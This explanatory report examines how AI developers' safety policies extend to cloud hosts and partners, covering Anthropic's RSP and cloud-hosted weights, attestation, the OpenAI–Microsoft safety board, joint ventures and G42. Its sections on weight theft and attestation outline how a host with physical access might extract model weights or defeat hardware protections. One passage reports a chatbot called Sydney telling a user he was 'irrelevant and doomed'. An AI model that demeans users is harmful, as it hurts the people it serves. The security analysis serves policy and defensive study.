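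In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, alleging that the brands had failed to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and had not negotiated feasible terms. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases. The tribunal let the complaints proceed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PCA allows complaints to proceed against 2 fashion brands*, but kept the brands' names confidential.

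One brand settled in December 2017 and the other soon afterwards. IndustriALL reported that the second settlement covered more than 150 factories and that the two together covered well over 200. The tribunal formally closed both cases on 17 July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). By then the brands had met all the terms, including paying more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to IndustriALL (2018).

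UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, said the cases proved that the Accord could hold companies accountable. The unions did get money out of reluctant brands, which the Walmart workers never managed. But $2.3 million is only about $11,500 for each of 200 factories, and far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that, according to Short and colleagues, brands agreed to spend on repairs under the Accord. The threat of arbitration may have mattered more than the two cases if it persuaded other brands to pay without going to arbitration, but two settlements can't show how often that happened.

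Confidentiality weakened the threat, because customers could not avoid two unnamed brands and other unions could not learn which companies had fallen behind. On the other hand, a brand may be more willing to settle if it can avoid public embarrassment, and getting the factories repaired mattered more than having a famous defendant.

Because both brands settled, the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the Accord, or on how much a brand must pay to make repairs "financially feasible". A union with a similar complaint would have to argue that point from the beginning. The Accord also covered only fire and building safety, so an underpaid worker still had to rely on local law or a brand's own code. By the time of the first settlement, a new Accord was open to brands, and Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* discussed the two cases partly for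 companies deciding whether to sign it. The cases gave those companies reason to expect that the unions would enforce the new agreement.

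## Anthropic's security commitments and the cloud companies that host Claude

Anthropic promised in 2025 to protect its most capable Claude models against most kinds of thief, including corporate espionage teams. But copies of the weights run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the promise does not bind those companies. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic employees disagreed, largely over whether a cloud company's staff count as "insiders". By July 2026 the policy no longer had a specific requirement for models in partners' data centres.

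### What the 2025 policy required

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 2.2 (Anthropic, 2025) grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the default. ASL-3 applied if, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

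ASL-3 had a deployment standard, to stop users from misusing a model, and a security standard, to stop thieves from taking its weights. The last criterion in both, on "third-party environments", required Anthropic to document how its models would meet all the other criteria even in a partner's environment, which "may have a different set of safeguards".

This criterion bound Anthropic but not the host. If Amazon's security weakened, Anthropic would have to either persuade Amazon to fix the problem or stop using its servers.

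Still, Anthropic needed more than the host's signature to satisfy the criterion, because the models had to meet the standard wherever they ran. The US defence department's rule on outside cloud providers is similar, but a defence contractor answers to the government and can face a fraud case. Under the RSP, Anthropic's own chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. They then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

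If a model failed the standard and no temporary measures could make up for the failure, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete its weights. Anthropic would need the host's help to do either on the host's servers, including for any backup or test copies.

The deployment standard raises a different problem because a host may not let the developer see what users type, as is the case with Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic's page of RSP versions (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 with four layers of protection against misuse. The table shows what each layer would need from such a host.

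| Planned layer | What it does | What Anthropic would need from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Adjust the safeguards to the customer, after vetting anyone who needs looser ones | Information about customers, or vetting by the host |
| Real-time classifiers | Check prompts and answers as the model runs, and block dangerous ones | Permission to run the classifiers beside the model |
| Later monitoring | Analyses the same text more thoroughly | Access to stored text, or a host that does the analysis |
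| Response to jailbreaks | Finds and patches new ways around the safeguards | Reports of suspicious use, and quick installation of updates |

A host can run the classifiers without sharing any prompts with Anthropic. Monitoring prompts afterward is harder to arrange because someone has to store and examine what users typed, and many business customers choose a cloud platform partly to avoid that. Anthropic listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among its remaining challenges.

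### Which thieves were in scope

Under the security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. It listed these attackers as in scope:

- hacktivists
- criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

It excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack from unknown software flaws.

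Footnote 11, attached to the words "internal employees", narrowed the promise further. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insider risk, which comes from insiders with no access to systems that process the weights. The promise excluded insiders whom a state had compromised and "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic had widened this exclusion in version 2.2, on 14 May 2025. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets around the safeguards for almost any request) than through theft. It said the few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to the risk.

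### Habryka's argument

Habryka started from the idea that a model's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. He then argued in four steps:

1. Corporate espionage teams are in scope, and Anthropic made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer it too. The weights were therefore probably in many ordinary data centres.
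3. If a senior executive at one of these companies gave the order, its espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers. It could alter the access logs, for instance, or divert a copy meant for a new server to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a server without much difficulty.

If all four steps are right, Anthropic was not highly protected against a group that it had named.

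Habryka also considered whether the three cloud companies might be among the ten or so non-state groups that Anthropic had excluded. He thought they weren't, because a team that can open the server doesn't need to discover a new software flaw. Counting all companies with that much hacking ability would also make it hard to keep the list to about ten.

The second and third steps rely partly on inference. The regions where customers can buy Claude show roughly where it runs, but not how the host has secured those servers. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof access logs there, but did not know.

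Habryka also didn't think a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. One critic thought even 6% was much too high, since the theft would be a serious crime and the company would lose more if caught than it could gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for less.

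A constant 6% chance each year would mean a 46% chance of at least one attempt in ten years (1 − 0.94¹⁰), which seems too high for companies whose cloud businesses depend on customers' trust. But even if theft was unlikely, Anthropic could still have been breaking its promise, because it had promised protection against certain groups whether or not they were likely to attack. Habryka complained that the policy committed Anthropic to something it wasn't doing, though he did not think that hosting Claude this way was especially reckless.

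### Whether a host's staff are insiders

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the May 2025 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at a partner company who have authorised access, citing a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

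The policy did not define "insider", but its wording supports Habryka's reading, since the footnote is attached to "internal employees". In defending the May change, Anthropic also referred to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". If the exclusion covered everyone at three cloud companies who could reach the servers, that number might not be small. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed from reading the policy.

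Karnofsky had taken the footnote to mean that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, which he doubted. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

His narrower reading makes the exclusion more reasonable, but it also brings back Habryka's original objection. On that reading, a data-centre manager who can reach the servers but has no permission to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic did promise protection against theft by such a manager. Whether it kept the promise depends on how hard the theft would be. Karnofsky guessed, without confidence, that it would be quite difficult, while Habryka thought a well-supported team could do it.

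Karnofsky also appealed to the policy's purpose. At this level of capability, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, and a cloud company that stole Claude to study it would have no reason to give it to them. This is a good reason to exclude cloud companies, but Anthropic should have done so openly. A reader who saw "corporate espionage teams" on the list would reasonably assume that it included teams at the companies holding the weights.

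Neither persuaded the other. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would accept his reading, and Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. A contract with a cloud host could avoid this dispute by defining insiders by what they can access and making each company responsible for its own staff.

### How hard the theft would be

Another participant disputed that physical access would be enough, citing Amazon. Amazon's servers use a system called Nitro, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data. No administrator account can override it, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine those claims.

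That is decent evidence that Nitro would stop a curious technician or a bribed administrator. It is weaker evidence that Nitro would prevent Habryka's scenario, in which a senior executive orders the theft, because Amazon designs Nitro and could in principle change it. Nitro protects a customer's account from the people who run the underlying servers, but on Bedrock the account that holds the developer's software belongs to AWS, so Amazon also needs controls on the staff who run that account. A review of Amazon's design is also little help in judging Google's or Microsoft's.

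Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated its protections. He pointed to a paper Anthropic had published on confidential inference, which means running a model so that even the computer's owner cannot read the data or the weights.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing uses the processor to seal off part of a computer from everyone else, including the computer's owner. Attestation is cryptographic proof from the hardware of which software is running there. With both, a developer could check some facts about a host's servers without taking the host's word for them. For a model like Claude, the process would work roughly as follows:

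1. Anthropic gives the host an encrypted copy of the weights and keeps the key, K.
2. The host starts the approved software in a sealed area of the computer. The processor encrypts that area's memory, so anyone who copies it gets unreadable data.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the software, h = H(software). This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software even slightly.
4. The processor signs h with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. It signs two other items along with h: a random number that Anthropic has just sent, which stops the host from reusing an old proof, and a public key created inside the sealed area.
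5. Anthropic checks the signature and compares h with the hash of the software it approved. If they match, it uses the public key to encrypt K, so that only the sealed area can read K and decrypt the weights.

If the host has altered the software, h will be different and Anthropic will not send the key. A contract would give Anthropic a claim against the host after a breach, but this check keeps the altered software from getting the weights.

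Attestation could also help prevent misuse. If the approved software includes Anthropic's classifiers, a matching hash shows that the host has installed them. Anthropic could also withdraw a model by refusing to issue new keys. Servers that already had the key would keep running the model until they restarted, unless the software had to renew its authorization at regular intervals.

These methods have serious limits, and the one most relevant to Habryka's scenario is their vulnerability to physical attack. Someone with physical access to the server can attach equipment to the wiring between the processor and its memory, or measure the chip's power use for clues to the secret keys. Chipmakers have generally excluded some physical attacks from what they promise to withstand.

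Large models also run mostly on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. The accelerator and its connection to the main processor need protection too, because a thief could read the weights as they pass through either one, even if the main processor is sealed.

Anthropic may also have to rely on the host to vouch for the hardware. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips from Amazon and Google. A host that also designs the chip may control the secret key behind the proof. An outside laboratory could examine the design, but Anthropic would still have to trust the host to install chips that match it.

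A matching hash shows that the software is the version Anthropic approved, but that version may still have flaws. Every update changes the hash, so Anthropic has to approve each update before the host can use it, which could delay an urgent security fix.

Habryka took Anthropic's paper as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet follow all of the paper's recommendations, most of which he thought were not standard practice. That is plausible, although a company may also publish a design that it already partly uses. A contract would still have to cover what hardware attestation cannot prove, by requiring the host to guard the building, report break-ins, and let Anthropic or an outside expert inspect the machines.

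### What remains in the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It explained that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states as "currently not possible".

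The criterion on third-party environments does not appear in the main text or appendices of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the changelog does not mention its removal. Anthropic probably removed it in the February rewrite. The changelog describes that rewrite only as comprehensive, but lists the changes made in later versions.

| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
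|---|---|---|
| Models in a partner's environment | Anthropic documents how they meet the ASL-3 standards | No specific requirement |
| Attackers | A list of groups in and out of scope for ASL-3 | No such list. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Insiders with access to the weights | Out of scope for ASL-3 | In scope in the industry recommendations for AI that could automate top-level research |
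| Major contracts | The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews them for consistency with the policy | The same |
| A model that falls short | Anthropic restricts it and, as a last resort, withdraws it or deletes the weights | Anthropic reports on the risks, and commits to delay only in certain situations involving competitors |

Since the removal, an employee or outside reviewer can no longer point to a sentence in the policy and ask for the document it required. The removal doesn't show that Anthropic lowered its security at the cloud companies. Clinton had said the ASL-3 protections applied there, and Anthropic still plans to keep those protections at least as strong.

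Version 2.2 already required the officer to review contracts. Anthropic has since changed the wording from "major contracts (i.e., deployment partnerships)" to "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)". On a literal reading, the duty now extends to other major contracts, such as those for computing power.

This review is the natural time to add flow-down terms, but it can only be as strict as the policy it is based on. A hosting contract that gave Anthropic no way to check the host's security should have worried the officer under version 2.2, because Anthropic had to show that its models met the standard on the host's systems. The same contract might pass under version 3.4.

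Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It has promised to keep its practices in line with the safeguards the reports describe, or to report noteworthy changes. If a report described the protections at a cloud host, that description would therefore become a commitment of sorts. But Anthropic may redact the public version to meet contractual obligations to third parties, so a confidentiality clause in a hosting contract could keep the description from the public.

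An outside reviewer would see a much fuller version. Anthropic must arrange a review if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that could automate Anthropic's research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

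Both versions also provide for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not judge outcomes, so under version 2.2 it could have confirmed that Anthropic had written a document about its cloud hosts without finding out whether the servers were secure. Anthropic reported that its own review in 2024 found lapses such as finishing a round of tests three days late. A company can notice its own missed deadlines much more easily than a weakness in someone else's data centre.

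Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026, which would make it awkward to pass the policy on by reference. If a hosting contract referred to "the current RSP", Anthropic could change the host's duties whenever it liked, and the host would probably refuse to sign. If the contract named version 2.2, the host would be working to a text that Anthropic had replaced. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise the policy, though readers could easily get the impression that it was binding. Stating the security measures themselves in the contract would be better.

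### Hosts with frameworks of their own

Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which build their own models and host those of other developers, also have safety frameworks. Anthropic says that Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted frameworks broadly similar to its RSP within a few months of the first version. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in 2025. OpenAI's position is mostly like Anthropic's, since it relies on Microsoft and others to host its models.

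The hosts' frameworks mainly cover the models each company builds. A promise by Google to protect the weights of its Gemini models does not automatically extend to a copy of Claude in the same building. The two companies may also disagree about how dangerous a model is, and Anthropic would want to set the level of protection for Claude based on its own assessment.

A hosting contract could still use the host's framework by requiring the host to protect Claude at least as well as its own most capable model. The host would already have the staff and equipment, so the extra cost should be modest. But that standard would be too low if the host's own models were less dangerous than Claude, and the host could weaken the protection for both at once, so the contract would also need to set a fixed minimum level of protection.

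Anthropic's industry recommendations suggest another approach. For AI that could automate top-level research, they call for security against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to protect their weights from one another, so if it covered Google, Anthropic could host Claude there without defending it against Google. This might be reasonable if outsiders could check that every member was following the rules, but the espionage team Habryka describes would presumably also work for a company that had promised to follow them.

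### Anthropic's bargaining position

Anthropic would have to negotiate security terms with companies it depends on heavily. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' account of Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. In the filing, Anthropic describes the three as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

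Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes this money, about $269 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic therefore has much less leverage than it had before it signed, because any threat to leave a host over poor security is weaker unless the contract releases it from the payments in that case.

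Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that possible conflicts of interest could affect its access to computing power. A developer short of computing power may hesitate to press its supplier to accept an intrusive inspection.

The hosts would also lose money if Claude's weights were stolen. Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales through their platforms in 2025, and Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. A theft from one of Amazon's data centres would damage that investment and alarm its other cloud customers. Amazon therefore has good reason to guard against outside thieves, and it might accept strict terms on access logs, incident reports and deletion at little extra cost. It has less reason to let a competitor's engineers inspect its hardware,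 so the two companies would probably find it easier to agree on an independent inspector they both trust.

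## OpenAI, Microsoft and G42: partnerships and joint ventures

Microsoft provides cloud computing to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but it also has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, and in October 2025 it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. OpenAI therefore can't give Microsoft safety instructions the way it could a subcontractor. The two companies set up a joint board to review new models, but Microsoft reportedly tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Similarly, a developer's policies don't automatically bind a joint venture that it partly owns. But G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, accepted binding security terms from Microsoft in 2024, when it needed the US government's permission to get advanced chips.

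### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in another product. The review included tests of the model's capabilities. The companies had set up the process in 2021 and had used it for several models, including GPT-4.

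With a flow-down clause, one company has to accept the other's safety framework. A joint board avoids this difficulty because both companies take part in the decision. Microsoft could apply its Responsible AI Standard in the review, and OpenAI could draw on its experience of building the models.

But a joint board's effectiveness depends on its rules for disagreements, including who has the final say if OpenAI's members think a model needs another month of testing and Microsoft's members want to launch. The companies do not appear to have published the board's voting rules or said what happens to a company that launches without approval.

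### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies he posted were authentic, but they resembled those that testers of Bing's new chatbot received three months later. Microsoft then said it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor.

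Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave a more serious account to the New York Times that June (republished by the NZ Herald). Some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing in the 2022 test contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching Bing more widely.

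Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

Madhyamam also summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

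Microsoft has confirmed which model it used, but the claim that it skipped the review still depends on former OpenAI employees and the *New Yorker*'s reporting. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but the later investigation supports it, and Microsoft's mistaken denial makes its own version harder to trust.

Shaw also said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft says the board's processes date from 2021, so some kind of review probably existed when the Indian test took place. Microsoft might have argued that a small test was neither a release nor a deployment. That argument would be weak, because ordinary people were using the chatbot without knowing what it was. A contract could rule it out by requiring review before anyone outside the two companies uses a model.

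OpenAI also had trouble influencing the full launch. It warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unfinished GPT-4 into Bing, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Even if OpenAI had a good legal claim against Microsoft, it would have been reluctant to sue its main investor and cloud host over a test. An automatic remedy would be more useful. For example, a company that skips a review could lose access to the next model until an outside expert has examined what happened. That would work only if OpenAI could withhold the model, so it would have to keep the weights, or the key to decrypt them, from Microsoft until the board had recorded its approval.

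A developer's own management can also bypass a safety board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She also testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth. If the rules had required a written decision that both companies' directors could read, Murati could have checked what Altman told her, and McCauley would not have had to rely on a conversation after a meeting.

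### The 2025 agreement and the 2026 amendment

OpenAI and Microsoft have published summaries of their current deal, but not the contracts. OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April 2026. The terms refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer program that can do anything a person can.

| Matter | October 2025 | April 2026 |
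|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Runs to 2032 and includes models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. No mention of guardrails |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End when a panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Microsoft may pursue it alone or with others. Compute thresholds apply if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property before OpenAI declares AGI | No mention |
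| Declaring AGI | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel verifies the declaration | No mention |
| Hosting | Products that developers reach through OpenAI's interface run only on Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, but normally launches them first on Microsoft's |
| Revenue share | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI |

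The phrase about guardrails is the only safety term in either list. It could mean filters on what the models will answer, limits on who may use them, or tests OpenAI must complete before handing them over. The summary also doesn't specify who decides what is "appropriate". Read literally, the phrase applies only to models made after AGI. A model could help someone attack a power grid long before it can do everything a person can, so the phrase would take effect too late for some of the risks safety frameworks cover.

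The expert panel checks whether OpenAI is right to declare AGI, because the answer affected the two companies' rights and payments. It doesn't check whether the model is safe to release.

The terms on access are hard to follow. Microsoft's research rights include "models intended for internal deployment or research only", and these rights can end early. But model weights do not count as research, and Microsoft keeps its rights to those. Lockwood, in notes on the agreement, also finds the distinction unclear. It matters greatly for safety because if OpenAI builds a model, finds that it is dangerous and keeps it for internal research, Microsoft may still be able to demand the weights. OpenAI's decision would then keep the model from the public but not from Microsoft, which would also have to secure a copy.

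The compute thresholds probably limit how much computing power Microsoft may use to train an AGI with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI described them as "significantly larger" than the systems that trained the leading models of the time, so they would not have constrained Microsoft much at first. They do not apply to models Microsoft builds without OpenAI's technology. For those models, Microsoft would be a competing developer with its own safety framework, and this agreement would give OpenAI no say over them.

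Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the amendment as ending the link between AGI and the revenue share. This removes a bad incentive in the 2025 terms, under which OpenAI could save money by getting the panel to accept an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. The amendment may have left the panel, the guardrails and the compute thresholds in place, since contract terms usually stay in force unless an amendment changes them, but the announcement doesn't make this clear.

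Microsoft seems to have fought harder over commercial rights than over safety, at least in public. When Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft, but did not go to court. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a post on Microsoft's blog that OpenAI's new funding and partners had not changed the October terms, but they changed those terms about two months later.

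Neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, in its Foundry service in September 2026. The published terms do not show whether the joint board had to approve that launch or whether OpenAI could have stopped it.

### Why a parent's policy does not bind a joint venture

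A joint venture is often a separate company with its own contracts, staff and debts. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) the House of Lords confirmed that a company is a different legal person from its owner, even if one man holds nearly all the shares. When a developer writes "we will test our models before release", "we" means the developer, and a company it half owns has not made that promise. Some statutes count affiliates as part of the developer, but a voluntary policy can't bind them by itself.

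The parent may still be liable to outsiders. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), villagers in Zambia sued over pollution from a copper mine, and the UK Supreme Court let them proceed against the mine's English parent company. The court reasoned that a parent might owe a duty of care if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not. A developer that advertises one safety policy for all its ventures could run the same risk. But a claim after the harm is a poor substitute for making the venture follow the policy.

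The simplest way to bind a venture is for its board to adopt the policy. Employees then have to follow it as a company rule, and the board can discipline those who do not, but the board can also repeal it at its next meeting. Directors generally owe their duties to the venture, not to the parent that appointed them. A director appointed by the developer would therefore have a conflict of interest if they wanted to delay a product because its failure would embarrass the developer, when the venture would only lose money from the delay.

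A shareholders' agreement can make a joint venture's safety policy harder to repeal. It usually lists reserved matters, which are decisions the venture can't take without the consent of a particular shareholder. For an AI venture, the list might include changing the safety policy, releasing a model above a capability threshold, moving the weights to a new host, or replacing the head of security. If the venture tried to do any of these without the developer's required consent, the developer could ask a court for an injunction.

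The venture itself should sign too, because English law lets directors follow an agreement their company has properly made, even if it limits their later choices. However, in *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992), the House of Lords held that a company could not contract out of its statutory power to increase its share capital, though its shareholders could validly promise each other how they would vote. Getting promises from both the company and its shareholders is therefore safest.

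A veto can stop the venture from doing something dangerous, but it can't make the venture do something useful, such as pay for better security. Another drawback is that the other shareholder will want vetoes of its own.

OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft shows how a partner's veto can undo a safety promise. OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that was closer to building AGI safely and help it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, made this his top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew's account of the *New Yorker* investigation. This meant OpenAI could no longer keep its promise without Microsoft's permission. Microsoft understandably wanted a veto because it was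 about to invest in a company that had promised to give its resources to a rival under certain conditions.

The developer can also put safety conditions in the technology licence, so that the venture may use the model only if it logs access, reports incidents and follows the usage policy. This gives the developer more power than a board vote, because it can withdraw a model the venture needs. The licence still protects the developer if it later sells its shares.

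The wording of the licence affects the remedy. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who broke the conditions of an open-source licence could be liable for copyright infringement, not just breach of contract, which makes it easier to get an injunction. Whether copyright protects model weights is still unsettled, so a developer should also rely on confidentiality terms and trade-secret law. Better still, the developer should run the model on its own servers and let the venture send requests to it, so that it can cut off access in minutes. If the venture holds the weights, the developer has to get them deleted and prove that no copies remain.

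### Stargate and SB OAI Japan

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a new company to build data centres for it. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* mentions two of Stargate's partners, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Under the announced plan, SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son was to be chairman.

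Operational control would help OpenAI more than a veto would, because the people who run a data centre decide who gets a key card and what the cameras record. It would help less with expensive measures, such as replacing thousands of servers with ones that support stronger attestation, which SoftBank would presumably have to fund. The announcement did not include any reserved matters or security conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could insist on such upgrades.

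SB OAI Japan is a better test case for a joint venture that sells AI, because OpenAI and the SoftBank group each own half. It offers Japanese companies Crystal intelligence, a package of OpenAI's business products. It is a *godo kaisha*, a type of Japanese company that its owners manage themselves unless its articles provide otherwise. It may therefore have no conventional board to adopt a safety policy, in which case the owners would have to adopt one together.

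If every important decision needs both owners' consent, the terms in the founding documents are hard for either owner to change alone. If those documents require the venture to follow OpenAI's usage policy, SoftBank would need OpenAI's consent to weaken that rule. If they don't mention the policy, OpenAI would need SoftBank's consent to add it, and SoftBank could ask for something in return. A developer should therefore settle the safety terms before it forms the venture.

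In either case, OpenAI's best protection is probably the licence. SB OAI Japan has little to sell without OpenAI's models, and if it reaches them through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can apply its normal monitoring and suspend a customer who breaks the rules. SoftBank would want protection against arbitrary suspensions, such as a written reason and a quick appeal to an independent expert. OpenAI could agree to that and still keep the power to suspend access immediately in an emergency.

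### G42's assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to a New York Times report that GZERO Media quotes. Alexis Serfaty, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the deal's purpose was to keep Chinese investment out of AI in the Middle East.

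G42 and Microsoft also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft (2024) describes it, despite its name, as an agreement between the two companies, developed "in close consultation" with the US and UAE governments. Both companies committed to obey US and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* adds that the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

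These are headings, and the standards do not appear to be public. "Responsible AI" could mean that G42 must test models for dangerous capabilities, or merely that it must have a written policy on fairness. The heading on export controls is easier to interpret, because American law sets out who may receive advanced chips.

Microsoft can enforce the agreement and check some of G42's conduct directly, since G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. Smith's seat on the board gives Microsoft another source of information, though as a director he has duties to G42 and may not be free to share everything he learns.

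The governments are in a weaker position because they are not parties to the contract. The UAE government would also be an odd choice of inspector. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the country's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. He has enough authority to make G42 comply, but he would be checking his own company. He also chairs MGX, which invested in Stargate, so OpenAI should care how well these assurances work.

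### Export licences as a public sanction

The US government can punish a breach without relying on the contract. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. Officials can attach conditions to the licence, for example on who may use the chips, how the data centre's operator must guard them and what it must report.

Export licences have their own version of flow-down. The licence holder must tell the other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them and, if the licence requires it, get their written acknowledgement. A data-centre operator abroad can therefore have duties under a licence that the US government issued to a chip seller or a cloud company.

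The process would work roughly like this for a company that wants to put chips in a G42 data centre:

1. The company applies to the US Commerce Department and describes the chips, the site and the users.
2. The department grants a licence with conditions, for example that no Chinese company may use the chips.
3. The company passes these conditions to G42 and puts matching terms in the hosting contract.
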